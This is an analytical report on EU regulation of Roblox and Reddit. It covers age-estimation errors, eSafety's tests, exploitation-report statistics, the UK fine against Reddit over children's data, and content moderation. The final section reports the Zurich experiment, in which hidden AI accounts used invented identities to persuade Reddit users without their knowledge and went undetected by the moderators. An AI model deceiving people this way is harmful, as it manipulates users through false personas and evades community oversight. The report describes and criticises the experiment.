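The ACM can continue its investigation after the designation, but it now shares the power to enforce Article 28 with the Commission. Under *Article 56*, the Commission would displace the ACM only where it has opened proceedings "for the same infringement". Proceedings under Article 28 over violent experiences and purchase design would displace the Dutch investigation on those points. The ACM could continue if the Commission opened proceedings over how Roblox handles reports of illegal content, because that concerns a different duty, or if it only requested information, because that does not open proceedings.

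The harder case would arise under Articles 34 and 35, which set duties on systemic risks. From January 2027 the Commission could use them to examine the same games and purchase screens as the ACM. On a literal reading, failing to assess a risk is a different infringement from failing to protect minors, so both cases could run at once. Roblox would then have to answer to two authorities about the same features and would have good grounds to complain about duplication. The authorities can avoid this by working together, as the ACM and the Commission now do on Snapchat.

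The timing favours letting the ACM finish. Its investigation is estimated to take 12 months and should end at about the time the extra duties begin. The ACM has also been gathering information from Roblox since 2025, and a new Commission case under Article 28 would have to repeat some of that work or take it over. However, the Commission may prefer to set the standard itself for the first game designated as a very large online platform, particularly because its own guidelines are at issue and a Dutch decision would affect children in every member state.

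Roblox will also have to meet a higher standard than the one the ACM is applying. The Commission warns in the guidelines that a very large platform may need to do more to satisfy Articles 34 and 35, even if it adopts all the recommended measures. It allows such a platform to combine its review of risks to minors with its wider assessment of systemic risks. Even if the ACM clears Roblox under Article 28, the company will still have to show the Commission that it has looked for and reduced these risks.

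## Roblox: adults contacting children, and the age checks meant to stop it

When the Dutch regulator raised concerns about adults contacting children on Roblox, the company pointed to its new age checks for chat. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, tested the platform after the checks began and found that adults could still contact children in other ways. From January 2027, Roblox will have to assess and reduce such risks in the EU, though they were not the legal ground for its designation.

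### How the age checks work

People can play on Roblox without proving their age, but they need to pass an age check before they can chat. The main method is facial age estimation, in which users record their face with a phone or computer camera and an AI model estimates their age. An outside company, Persona, runs the model, and Roblox says Persona deletes the images after processing them. Users aged 13 or over can show an identity document instead.

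Under the scheme Roblox announced in November 2025, the age check puts each user into one of six groups: under 9, 9 to 12, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, 18 to 20, and 21 or over. Users can chat with their own group and the groups next to it, so a 12-year-old can chat with people up to the age of 15. For children under 9, chat stays off unless a parent allows it. Children under 13 could not use voice chat at all, and in September 2025 Roblox promised to block it between adults and 13- to 15-year-olds as well, according to eSafety's *Roblox commits to lift game to protect kids from online grooming*.

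Neighbouring age groups can talk to each other, so some minors can still chat with adults. For example, a 17-year-old can chat with a 20-year-old. Roblox probably allows this because a strict cutoff at 18 would separate school friends when one turned 18 before the other.

The checks became compulsory for chat in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in the first week of December 2025, with the rest of the world to follow in January, as SBS's *Roblox to introduce age-guessing tech ahead of Australia's youth social media ban* (2025) reported. Dutch children therefore faced the checks about two months before the ACM opened its investigation. Roblox told investors that 45 per cent of its daily users worldwide had completed a check by the end of January, which sorted them into groups. The rest should have had no access to chat, but the figure doesn't measure how many people were getting past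 the system.

In May 2026, Roblox added two new kinds of account for under-16s in Australia, Roblox Kids and Roblox Select, according to The Nightly's *Anika Wells puts Roblox on notice over child safety* (2026). Engadget's *Roblox vows to make changes* dates the worldwide launch to June and reports that chat is off by default on Kids accounts.

Roblox has a fair claim to be ahead of its competitors on age checks. Fortnite and Minecraft still rely on users to state their own age, and let anyone who claims to be an adult use features that eSafety considers high-risk, according to The Queenslander's *Online gaming giants told to lift safety standards* (2026).

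### What an error of one year can do

When Roblox announced the checks, its chief safety officer, Matt Kaufman, said the software's estimates from a person's face were typically within one or two years of the true age for people between 5 and 25. The age groups for minors are only two to four years wide, so an error of that size can easily put someone in the wrong group.

Suppose the model estimates a 12-year-old's age as 13 and an 18-year-old's as 17. With correct estimates, the child would be in the 9-to-12 group and the adult in the 18-to-20 group, and the two could not chat. These one-year errors put the child in the 13-to-15 group and the adult in the 16-to-17 group, which are adjacent, so the two can chat.

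The same error makes no difference for a 30-year-old. The model would have to guess about 12 years too low to put that person among the 16- and 17-year-olds, and lower still to let them contact a correctly grouped 12-year-old. Ordinary errors therefore mix children with older teenagers and very young adults much more often than with middle-aged adults. Rare large errors still matter on a platform this size. If the model put one adult in 1,000 in a children's group, it would misplace 1,000 of every million adults it checked.

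Roblox would need a safety margin on both sides of every age boundary to allow for errors in age estimation, because an adult who looks too young can gain access to children and a child who looks too old can be exposed to older users. A shop that uses age estimation to sell alcohol needs only one margin, so it can ask everyone who looks younger than 25 for a document. Roblox could ask borderline users for more proof, but many 12-year-olds have no identity document to hand, and its document check is only open to users aged 13 and over.

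Users can also evade the age check if someone else takes it for them. Wired reported in January 2026, soon after the worldwide launch, that the system had put some children in adult groups and some adults among teenagers, and that sellers were offering accounts that had already passed a check. Roblox acknowledged that some parents had taken the check on their children's behalf, which left the children with adult status. A more accurate model would not fix the problem of sold accounts or checks taken by parents, because the current model may have correctly estimated the age of the person who took the check, who was not the person who used the account afterwards.

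### What eSafety tested

The checks were partly a response to pressure from Australia, where the regulator, eSafety, estimates that about 1.7 million children use Roblox. In September 2025, after months of talks with eSafety, Roblox made nine safety commitments, including making under-16s' accounts private by default and introducing tools to stop adults from contacting under-16s without a parent's consent. In February 2026 eSafety announced that it would test the results itself (*Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming*).

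The tests found four gaps, which eSafety described when it announced the outcome in August:

- Adults could send connection requests to young Australian children without a parent's consent. Connections are Roblox's equivalent of a friends list.
- Adults and children could read and answer each other's posts on forums outside the games, again without a parent's consent.
- Anyone on Roblox could see a child's connections.
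- Anyone could also see a child's profile, including the account name, avatar and stated interests, and the child had no setting to hide it.

These gaps would exist even if every age estimate were correct. Someone the model had correctly identified as an adult could still send the request, because Roblox had restricted chat by age group but left other ways of making contact open.

eSafety is concerned with how grooming starts, which makes friend requests a risk as well as private messages. An offender may first contact a child in a game, then move the child to an encrypted messaging app or another service, according to eSafety's *Key Issues Brief* (2026), a set of notes prepared for a parliamentary hearing. Someone who can see a child's interests and friends' names can also easily pass for an acquaintance.

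The regulator's announcement does not give the number of accounts used in the tests or the number of requests the children's accounts received. The tests are strong evidence that these routes were open in early 2026, but they do not measure how often adults used them to harm anyone.

Two of the nine commitments Roblox made to eSafety in 2025 covered almost exactly the protections that were missing in the tests. Roblox nevertheless told The Nightly in August that it had "delivered on the commitments". The test results and Roblox's statement can both be right only if a connection request does not count as contact and an account with a visible profile can still be private, and a parent would be unlikely to read the commitments that way.

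### The undertaking of August 2026

On 20 August 2026 eSafety announced that it had accepted a court-enforceable undertaking from Roblox, a promise that a court can order the company to keep. The regulator had raised concerns that Roblox was breaking the mandatory standard for services that let users communicate, including online games. Roblox maintains that it complies with the law, and no court has ruled on whether it does.

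Roblox promised to stop adults from contacting children they do not know unless a parent consents, and to make children's accounts private by default. It must also offer accessible ways to report problems and tell users the outcome of their complaints. An independent auditor will assess how well the safety measures work, including age estimation. Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner of the Australian regulator, said the audit meant that Roblox could not "mark their own homework". It is the first outside audit that the regulator has required under the country's Online Safety Act.

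The audit may be the most useful of these measures. An auditor with access to Roblox's data could measure two things that averages over all ages would hide: how far the model's estimates differ from documented ages around 13, 16 and 18, where errors do the most damage, and how many adults end up in children's groups.

Roblox had three months to make the changes. The undertaking runs for three years, according to Sinha (2026) in *Roblox provides undertaking to strengthen child safety in Australia*. If Roblox breaks it, eSafety can ask the Federal Court to order compliance or make any other order the court thinks appropriate.

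On 2 October, about halfway through the three months, eSafety published a report on four gaming services: Roblox, Minecraft, Fortnite and Steam. The report was based on their answers to legally binding questions, sent in April, about the year to 20 March 2026. Some of the services had added protections since April, but the regulator still found significant gaps across the group. Roblox replied that it had one of the industry's largest trust and safety teams and said eSafety had acknowledged this. Inman Grant told Australian radio that "we'll have to see what they actually deliver in the coming months".

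The three months ended around 20 November. No public statement from eSafety or Roblox about compliance has emerged since, and no court action is known. Two weeks without news is weak evidence either way, particularly while an auditor still has work to do.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s does not cover Roblox. The ban exempts services whose sole or main purpose is playing online games with others. eSafety has placed Roblox in that category but says this could change if the platform or its use changes. The DSA has no such exemption for games.

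The undertaking covers only children in Australia. Roblox may well make the same changes elsewhere, since separate settings for each country are awkward to maintain, but the undertaking does not require it to. The Australian findings do not bind the ACM, but the ACM could repeat all four tests with accounts in the Netherlands with little effort.

### The 65,381 reports

On 12 August 2026 two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Durbin, opened an investigation into Roblox on behalf of the Senate's subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism. In their letter to the company, Hawley and Durbin (2026) wrote that it had reported 65,381 instances of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, more than double the number for 2024. The 2025 figure is the number that appears most often in coverage of Roblox and child safety.

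The senators' footnote cites a list of how many reports each company sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American non-profit organisation that receives such reports through its CyberTipline. The senators' word "instances" is less precise, because one report can involve several children, and several reports can concern one offender. Roblox (2025) put its own total for 2024 at 24,522 reports, so the increase from that year was about 167 per cent.

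The number of reports a company makes depends on how many crimes take place on its service, how many it notices and which it decides to report. American law requires companies to report exploitation they know about but does not require them to look for it, as *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of disclosures by 15 technology firms, explains. A platform that never searched its chats could therefore report almost nothing and look safer than one that searched them all.

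The legal duty to report also grew in 2024, when Congress passed the REPORT Act, which requires companies to report online enticement and child sex trafficking as well as abuse images. Enticement means communicating with someone believed to be a child in order to commit a sexual offence or an abduction, and it is the main danger on a platform where strangers chat. Reports of enticement from all sources rose by 158 per cent in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, which attributes part of the growth to the new law. Roblox's total grew at a similar pace, so the law probably explains some of the increase, although the published figures do not separate Roblox's reports by category.

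Roblox told PC Gamer that the rise reflected its continuing work to improve its systems (*US Senate launches investigation into Roblox*, 2026). This is partly right, but the only detection tool for which Roblox has published a number explains very little of the rise. Sentinel, an AI system that looks for patterns of grooming in chat, contributed to about 1,200 reports in the first half of 2025, according to Roblox (2025). Even at double that rate in the second half, it would have contributed to fewer than one in ten of the roughly 41,000 additional reports. If better detection caused most of the increase, it must have come mainly from other tools or more staff.

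Comparisons between companies are even less reliable as a guide to how dangerous each is to children. Roblox sent only about 0.3 per cent of the 21.3 million reports that NCMEC received in 2025, while Meta sent nearly 11 million, Snapchat about 752,000 and Discord nearly 490,000. Amazon's AI division sent some 1.1 million, about 17 times as many as Roblox, but then found on human review that 99.6 per cent of them were false positives, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) records.

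The count can also be too low. NCMEC complained to Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, that Roblox rarely reported "sadistic online exploitation", in which groups push children into harming themselves or others. Members of the public had sent many more such reports about Roblox than the company's own reporting would suggest. NCMEC called Roblox a "primary location where suspects meet and recruit minors for abuse", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). This criticism is more serious than the 65,381 figure because NCMEC sees reports from every company.

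In its reply of 22 April 2026, Roblox denied that its reports had significant quality problems. It said that NCMEC had given it only the number of public complaints, without the usernames it would need to investigate them. It also said that if an offender only suggests moving to another app, Roblox would probably have nothing to report to NCMEC, even though the suggestion breaks its own rules. That is a reasonable defence, but it also means that when abuse begins with a meeting on Roblox and continues elsewhere, the crime may appear only in another company's report total.

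The figure for 2026 will be hard to compare with this one. In a second letter, dated 21 May, Roblox told Grassley that it had changed its threshold for reporting to send fewer reports that police could not act on. The total could therefore fall even if children are no safer. By August, NCMEC was satisfied that Roblox had significantly improved its reports, for instance by making clear which of several children in a chat was the victim.

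None of these totals gives a separate figure for the EU, so they do not show how many of Roblox's reports involved European children. American companies report on their users worldwide, and 77 per cent of all reports in 2025 concerned activity outside the United States.

### Evidence from outside the company

Police forces in England and Wales recorded more than 660 reports involving Roblox in 2025, 87 per cent more than the year before, according to data that ITV News obtained through freedom of information requests and STV News reported in *‘It’s where predators get children’*. The youngest alleged victim was five. The reports are allegations, many of them of grooming or sexual communication with a child. They do not depend on what Roblox's software detects, but they include only cases in which somebody went to the police and an officer noted the platform. Most victims of grooming probably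 never report it, so the true number could be far higher than 660. The growth rate is the least certain part of the finding, because heavy press coverage of Roblox may have prompted more families to come forward.

In 2025 Revealing Reality, a British research company, set up Roblox accounts for fictional users ranging from a five-year-old to adults over 40, and had them interact only with each other. The adult and child accounts could communicate during games, and the adult could use thinly coded language to ask for the child's contact details on another app. The study predates the age checks, which should now block that conversation in ordinary chat. It is still a useful baseline because it shows how easily adults could contact children when Roblox relied on the ages that users entered themselves.

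### The Senate inquiry and the American lawsuits

Hawley and Durbin asked Roblox for records going back to 2016 and set a deadline of 31 August, which happened to be the day of the EU designation. Several of their questions cover gaps in the public evidence. They want to know what share of abuse allegations a person investigated, what share of the reported accounts Roblox then banned, and how quickly banned users came back under new names.

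The senators also ask why the new age settings "do not apply to developer-created chat functions". Developers can build their own chat into a Roblox game, separate from the chat Roblox supplies. If the senators are right that the age groups do not govern these functions, an adult and a child could still talk inside such a game even if Roblox had placed both in the correct age group. That would be a larger gap than the friend requests eSafety found, because it would allow a whole conversation. Roblox is not known to have answered the question publicly.

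The company also faces lawsuits in the United States, where SBS counted more than 35 by November 2025. Louisiana, Kentucky, Texas, Florida and Los Angeles County are among the authorities that have taken legal action over child safety, according to PC Gamer. Nebraska sued in March 2026, and Florida has also opened a criminal investigation. Families have sued too, including a father near Chicago who alleges that a predator groomed his son on Roblox. Some of the families' suits also name Discord, which fits the pattern of adults first contacting children in a game and then moving the conversation to another service.

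The allegations in these cases have not been proved, and American courts will judge them under American law. European regulators may find the documents from the cases more useful than the rulings. Roblox's internal records on banned users who return, or on chat that developers built themselves, would help show whether its measures work.

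## Reddit: the British fine over children's data and the new limits on teenage accounts

On 24 February 2026 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced a £14.47 million fine against Reddit for unlawfully using children's personal data. The fine is legally unrelated to the DSA, which does not apply in the UK. In June, however, Reddit cited the DSA when it put new limits on teenagers' accounts in the EU.

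### How Reddit works

Users post text, links, images and videos in subreddits, where others comment and vote. Upvotes make a post more visible. Users can also follow each other, send private messages and join group chats. According to eSafety's *Reddit*, a guide to the site, topics range from puppies and children's shows to pornography and violence. Reddit's label for adult material is NSFW, short for "not safe for work".

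Reddit users post under usernames and need not reveal who they are, so they can ask about an illness, a debt or a violent partner without a colleague recognising them. Reddit therefore knows less about its users than a network built on real names does, and for years it didn't know their ages.

Reddit's minimum age is 13. In the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), users must also either meet their own country's legal age for using the site or have a parent's verifiable consent, according to *What is Reddit?*, an EU-backed guide from Better Internet for Kids.

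### Seven years without age checks

The ICO first picked out Reddit in 2021, when it looked for services that might be failing to follow its code on children's data. Reddit had no age gate, and the phone company O2 and the children's charity NSPCC had rated it "poor" for children's safety in a guide, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers* (2026).

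The resulting penalty notice runs to 200 pages and covers May 2018 to July 2025, according to Reed Smith's *UK ramps up underage user restrictions and enforcement*. Throughout that period, Reddit's terms barred children under 13, but nobody had to give an age to open an account. Reddit asked about age only when users wanted to see adult material, and it took their word that they were over 18.

Leiu reports in *ICO’s age assurance expectations and the £14.5m Reddit fine* that the regulator estimated about 537,000 children in the UK used Reddit in 2024, including 226,000 under 13. On those figures, about 42 per cent of these children were too young to use Reddit under its own rules.

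Reddit replied that under-13s made up only about 1 per cent of its users and that it had not designed the site to appeal to children, so checking everyone's age would have been disproportionate. This argument has some merit, because if the 1 per cent figure is right, Reddit would have had to check about 100 people to find each under-13. But the ICO considered the absolute number of children more important than their share, and noted that they could find pornography and discussions of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on the site. It gave Reddit's moderators limited credit because they mostly remove harmful material after people have had a chance to see it.

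### The rules Reddit broke

Under the UK GDPR, the main British data protection law, a company may use personal data only on certain lawful grounds. Reddit used children's data to choose what appeared in their feeds and to track what they did, including on advertisers' websites. It also shared the data with other companies. The ICO considered three grounds for using under-13s' data and rejected them all.

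The first was consent, which a parent must give or authorise for a child under 13. Reddit asked users to accept advertising and analytics cookies but did not make sure that a parent had given or authorised consent for these children. The second was a contract, but Reddit's terms excluded under-13s, so it had offered them no service and had no contract with them. The last was "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data for its own purposes unless the user's interests outweigh them. The ICO decided that the children's interests outweighed Reddit's.

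Reddit did not enforce the minimum age in its terms, so the rule did little to keep young children out. The rule also meant Reddit could not rely on the argument that it needed their data to provide a service they had signed up for.

The ICO's other main finding was that Reddit did not carry out a data protection impact assessment for children, including the 13- to 17-year-olds it allowed on the site, until January 2025. Companies must complete this structured study of the risks to people before using personal data in ways likely to put them at high risk. The regulator also found Reddit's privacy notice incomplete and unclear.

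### How the ICO set the fine

The regulator fined Reddit £14,472,500, according to its enforcement entry, ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026). ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026) lists four factors behind the sum: the number of children affected, the potential harm, the length of the infringement and Reddit's worldwide turnover.

A draft of the ICO's fining guidance, *Calculation of the appropriate amount of the fine*, describes the general method. The ICO sets a starting figure based on the seriousness of the infringement and on turnover. It then adjusts that figure for aggravating and mitigating factors and checks that the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

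Reddit's fine would have been £17.6 million, but the ICO lowered it after considering the company's arguments and revising parts of its assessment, according to MLex's *Reddit's £14.5m UK privacy fine was cut by almost a fifth* (2026). The ICO treated the age checks that Reddit introduced in July 2025 as a neutral factor, partly because Reddit had made such changes to comply with another law, the Online Safety Act.

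The fine, worth about $19.5 million, is larger than the £12.7 million TikTok was fined in 2023, also over children's data, but small for a company of Reddit's size. Reddit's advertising revenue was $762 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to PPC Land, so advertising brought in the amount of the fine in a little over two days.

### Reddit's reply and appeal

Reddit said the ICO wanted it to "collect more private information on every UK user" and called this "counterintuitive", according to *Reddit fined more than £14m over children's privacy failures*, a Sky News report published by MKFM. The company said it does not require users to share information about their identities because it is committed to their privacy and safety.

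This answers only part of the case. Reddit could have assessed the risks to teenagers without identifying anyone. The ICO also lets companies avoid age checks by giving every user the full protections of its children's code. But that option was not enough for under-13s, because the ICO expects companies that set a minimum age to enforce it.

The ICO noted on 1 April 2026 that Reddit had appealed to the First-tier Tribunal. No judgment was known by early December, so the fine could still change. The ICO is also reviewing the checks Reddit has used since July 2025, because new users still state their own age when they open an account and children can easily lie about it.

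### What the fine means for the DSA

PPC Land's *Reddit locks EU teen chat and ads* (2026) wrongly links the fine to the Online Safety Act, a British law on harmful content that a different regulator, Ofcom, enforces. The Information Commissioner, John Edwards, said the failings happened before the online safety rules took effect (Figueiredo, 2026).

The fine does not establish that Reddit broke the DSA. The ICO had to decide whether Reddit could lawfully use children's data and whether it had studied the risks. Compliance with Article 28 of the DSA depends on how well a platform protects minors, so a company can satisfy one law while breaking the other. A platform could get a parent's consent for every child's data and still let strangers message those children. It could also protect all its users well without knowing their ages, which Article 28 allows.

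The facts behind the fine are still relevant in the EU, where Reddit began checking ages for adult material in June 2026, 11 months later than in the UK and more than two years after the DSA's general duties began to apply. The Commission's voluntary guidelines on minors recommend age verification for pornography. They also recommend age estimation where a platform's terms set a minimum age, as SKW Schwarz's *Youth Protection in Digital Services in the EU* (2026) explains. No EU authority is known to have opened a case over the delay.

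The closest EU equivalent of the British case would be one under the GDPR, the EU data protection law from which the UK GDPR derives. When an online service relies on consent to use a child's data, the GDPR requires a parent's consent if the child is below an age that each member state sets between 13 and 16. In a country that has chosen 16, a regulator following the ICO's reasoning could ask how Reddit gets parents' consent for 14-year-olds, who meet its general minimum age.

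### The limits on teenage accounts in the EU

Since 24 June 2026, Reddit has restricted chat on teenagers' accounts in the EU, hidden their followers and made their profiles harder to find. Users aged 16 and 17 can change these settings, but those aged 13 to 15 cannot. Reddit also turns off personalised advertising for all teenagers and requires anyone it suspects of being under 18 to prove their age before seeing adult material.

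Reddit made the changes two months before its designation, and its help page cites the DSA. The limit on advertising is the least voluntary change, because Article 28 bans platforms from showing profiling-based advertisements to users they know are minors. Reddit can hardly claim not to know a user is a minor once it has classified the account as a teenager's.

Some of the protections date from December 2025, when Reddit introduced stricter chat settings and limits on personalised advertising for under-18s worldwide, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Adds Global Teen Safety Features Ahead of Australia Ban* (2025). The Independent's *Reddit adds safety features for teens everywhere after Australia social media ban* adds that under-18s also lost access to adult material. The main additions in June appear to have been the locked settings for 13- to 15-year-olds and the new age checks in the EU.

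To decide who is a teenager, Reddit first looks at what it already knows or can infer:

- the user's email address and its domain, including age estimates that outside companies derive from the address
- how long the account has existed
- which subreddits the user takes part in, since some attract particular age groups
- any date of birth the user has given, and any earlier age check.

If these clues indicate that a user is an adult, Reddit generally asks for nothing more. Otherwise it may ask for an age range from the user's Apple account or, in some regions, Google account. Alternatively, Persona, which also estimates ages for Roblox, can check the user's age from a selfie or an identity document. Users can ask Reddit to correct a wrong age.

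The clues work best for old accounts. A 15-year-old in 2026 was a baby in 2012, so an account opened that year almost certainly belongs to an adult. But a 13-year-old is likely to have a new account with little history. If that child gives a false date of birth and joins subreddits about football and video games, which also attract adults, Reddit has little evidence of the child's age except the email address. There are no known figures for how many teenagers the system misses or how many adults it wrongly restricts. The account settings also don't protect children who read Reddit without an account.

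### Age checks and anonymity

According to Social Media Today, Reddit says it was founded on the idea that people could join a serious conversation without giving away personal details. A leaked link between a passport and a username could seriously harm someone who writes about abuse or sexuality. Age checks can therefore discourage adults from using the site even if the checks work as promised.

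When Reddit began checking ages in the UK, David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, complained that people now had to "provide their papers" to use the internet. In the same BBC report, *Reddit starts verifying ages of users in the UK*, Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University said that children would always have ways around the checks, and that there would always be concerns about who keeps the data and for how long. EFF also argues that teenagers who cannot see adult material on moderated sites will look for it on worse ones. That is plausible for pornography, which is easy to find elsewhere, but it is a weak argument against restricting who can message a 14-year-old on Reddit.

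The first argument for verifying users' ages is that asking them to state their age often fails. In 2025 privacy regulators from several countries examined almost 900 websites and apps used by children. The regulators got around the age checks on 72 per cent of them, most often where users stated their own age, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Pseudonymity also has a drawback for children, because a child who receives a message from a username can't tell whether an adult sent it.

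Reddit can check a user's age without learning their name. Under the system it introduced in the UK, Persona sees the selfie or document but not which subreddits the person visits, while Reddit keeps only the result and the date of birth, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit deploys selfie and document age verification from Persona*. Persona promised to delete the photo within seven days, and Reddit says that in the EU Persona deletes users' information after three days. Persona also says it does not sell the data or use it to train AI models. Users have to rely on the companies' own assurances about these practices.

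Reddit tries to spare most adults a selfie, but to do so it has to analyse their email addresses and the communities they join, which also intrudes on their privacy. The EU's age-verification app may offer a better compromise. Its users can prove they are old enough without giving a website any other personal data, and its design should prevent any single company from tracking them across sites. In April 2026 the Commission recommended that member states make the app available by the end of the year. It could remove much of the risk of a data leak, but adults without a suitable phone or document would still need another way to prove their age.

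### Reddit's challenge to the Australian age limit

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect on 10 December 2025, covers Reddit but not Roblox. Reddit has challenged the law in court. It said it disagreed that the law covered it but would "take steps to comply", according to Biometric Update's *Reddit users' questions expose major shortcoming in age assurance effort*.

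In early November 2026, the High Court, Australia's highest court, heard challenges to the teen social media ban from Reddit and a libertarian advocacy group. Reddit's lawyer called the law "ill thought out" and a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). The second phrase matters more legally because the High Court has long held that Australia's constitution implies a freedom of political communication, though it contains no general right to free speech. The Express Tribune's *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step* (2026) reported that the government defended the ban on 4 November as a "modest" step to reduce harm.

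Reddit also told the court that it is not a social media site, according to TechSpot's *Reddit tells Australian court it isn't a social media site* (2026). If the court agrees, Reddit alone could be exempt from the ban, but a successful constitutional challenge could overturn the age limit for other platforms too. There was no known ruling by early December.

A ban on accounts is an awkward fit for Reddit because it does more to prevent contact with strangers than exposure to harmful content. A 15-year-old who loses an account can no longer receive private messages, but can still read whatever Reddit shows to logged-out visitors, and does so without the account's protective settings.

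The Australian ruling will not bind anyone in the EU, and the DSA sets no minimum age. But in November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for social media. Parents could consent for younger teenagers, and children under 13 would have no access. If the EU adopted such a limit, Reddit would have to find out which 13- to 15-year-olds had a parent's permission, which it cannot do from its current clues about age.

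## Reddit: illegal content, volunteer moderation and hidden AI accounts

Some risks on Reddit, such as illegal posts and automated accounts that pass for people, affect adults at least as much as children. Volunteer moderators do much of the work of keeping both off the site. The DSA will require Reddit to assess these risks from January 2027.

### Who removes what

According to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report* (2024), a filing to the state of California, Reddit's employees enforce site-wide rules, while moderators set and enforce further rules for their own subreddits. The debate forum r/changemyview, for example, bans AI-generated comments, but another subreddit could allow them.

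Other users can push a rude comment down the page by downvoting it, but downvotes do little about illegal content because they leave it online. A link to a pirated film may even move up the page because people like it.

In early 2024 Reddit published its sitewide rules and offered its product features in the same eight languages. The EU has 24 official languages, including Greek and Polish, which were not among the eight. In subreddits in those two languages, volunteer moderators were probably the only people likely to catch a threat that software had missed.

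Moderators have long had Automod, which filters posts by keywords and so can't distinguish an insult from a complaint about one. Reddit's newer Rules Hub uses a large language model to interpret the purpose of a community's rule, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Reddit lance un hub IA pour aider les modérateurs*. After testing it for several months in more than 700 communities, Reddit opened it to all new communities in August 2026 and planned a wider release. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools*, Reddit was also restricting access for people who do not log in. This could eventually lower the EU user count on which its designation is based.

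The company's own enforcement has also become more automated. Reddit now acts on hateful or violent content in under five seconds, down from hours, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026). No employee could read and judge a post that fast. The figure doesn't measure how often the system removes the wrong posts.

### What Reddit's figures show

Users shared more than 2.2 billion posts and comments in the second half of 2025, according to Reddit's transparency report for that period. Moderators and staff removed more than 150 million of them, or about one in 15.

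This total is a poor measure of how much illegal content is on Reddit. A post that a moderator deletes for a wrongly formatted title counts the same as a death threat that an employee deletes, and illegal posts that nobody noticed are not counted.

Van der Sar reports in *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop* that Reddit received 66,221 copyright takedown notices covering 465,803 items in the first half of 2026 and removed 258,855 of those items. It rejected 30 per cent of the notices outright, some because the post made fair use of the original. One came from a religious organisation that wanted two posts removed because they reproduced an internal announcement alongside extensive criticism. Because a notice is only an allegation, a platform that removed everything reported to it would also remove lawful criticism.

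Over the same period, the number of subreddits that Reddit banned for repeated copyright violations fell from 563 to 118. Reddit gave no explanation, and the drop could mean either that fewer communities were breaking the rules or that Reddit enforced them less strictly.

None of these figures covers the EU alone. The DSA requires Reddit to publish how many notices of illegal content and orders from national authorities it receives. Such reports now follow a common template, and the first in that format appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission. Press accounts of Reddit's latest transparency report do not give the EU numbers.

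Authorities around the world made 1,057 non-emergency legal requests for Reddit users' account data in the second half of 2024, 692 of them from the United States, according to CyberInsider's *Reddit Says U.S. Top Requester of User Account Data*. The 27 EU countries together therefore made at most 365. These requests are used to identify users and are separate from orders to remove content.

Some of these requests threaten lawful speech. In the first half of 2026, Reddit resisted four American grand jury subpoenas about posts on Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police, because it considered the posts protected by the US constitution. Prosecutors withdrew the demands or did not pursue them, according to *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026). Prosecutors issue these subpoenas without a judge, so a company can refuse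 and wait to see whether the prosecutors go to court.

### The Zurich experiment

The best-documented case of hidden AI accounts on Reddit took place in r/changemyview, a subreddit with about 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and researchers can count these deltas to measure persuasion.

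From November 2024 to March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated replies on Reddit's r/changemyview forum to test whether AI could change people's views. The team did not tell the users or the moderators. Willison (2025) notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them. The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

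Some of the accounts used invented life stories to support their arguments. 404 Media first reported, in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, that the AI had posed in separate comments as a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement.

The moderators learned of the experiment from an email the researchers sent them. The team apologised for breaking the ban on AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify the study "even if it meant disobeying the rules", according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. On 26 April 2025 the moderators told the community about the experiment, which they called "psychological manipulation", as quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*.

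Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. No lawsuit is known to have followed. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but said the lead researcher had received a warning. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had done the research.

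In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the AI comments persuaded people several times as often as human comments usually did. The paper never went through peer review, and the evidence would be weak even if it had. People who post in r/changemyview have asked to hear the other side, so they may be easier to persuade than people who come across a political argument by chance. A delta also records only what a person said in public that day, and they may have later returned to their old view.

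The invented life stories are a more serious problem. A user persuaded by a supposed survivor of sexual assault may have been responding to the false experience rather than the quality of the argument, and a person telling the same lie might have been just as persuasive. Because the researchers reviewed the comments, it is also hard to know how the AI would have performed on its own.

The experiment is much better evidence that such accounts can escape notice. The moderators of a strict, popular community learned of it only from the people who had run it, and Reddit said it had not known either. Its filters may have caught some of the accounts one by one, but nobody connected them. The accounts posted 1,700 comments over about four months, which is roughly 14 a day in total and less than one a day for each account. Someone trying to influence a few debates would be harder to spot than a spammer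 who needs thousands of posts.

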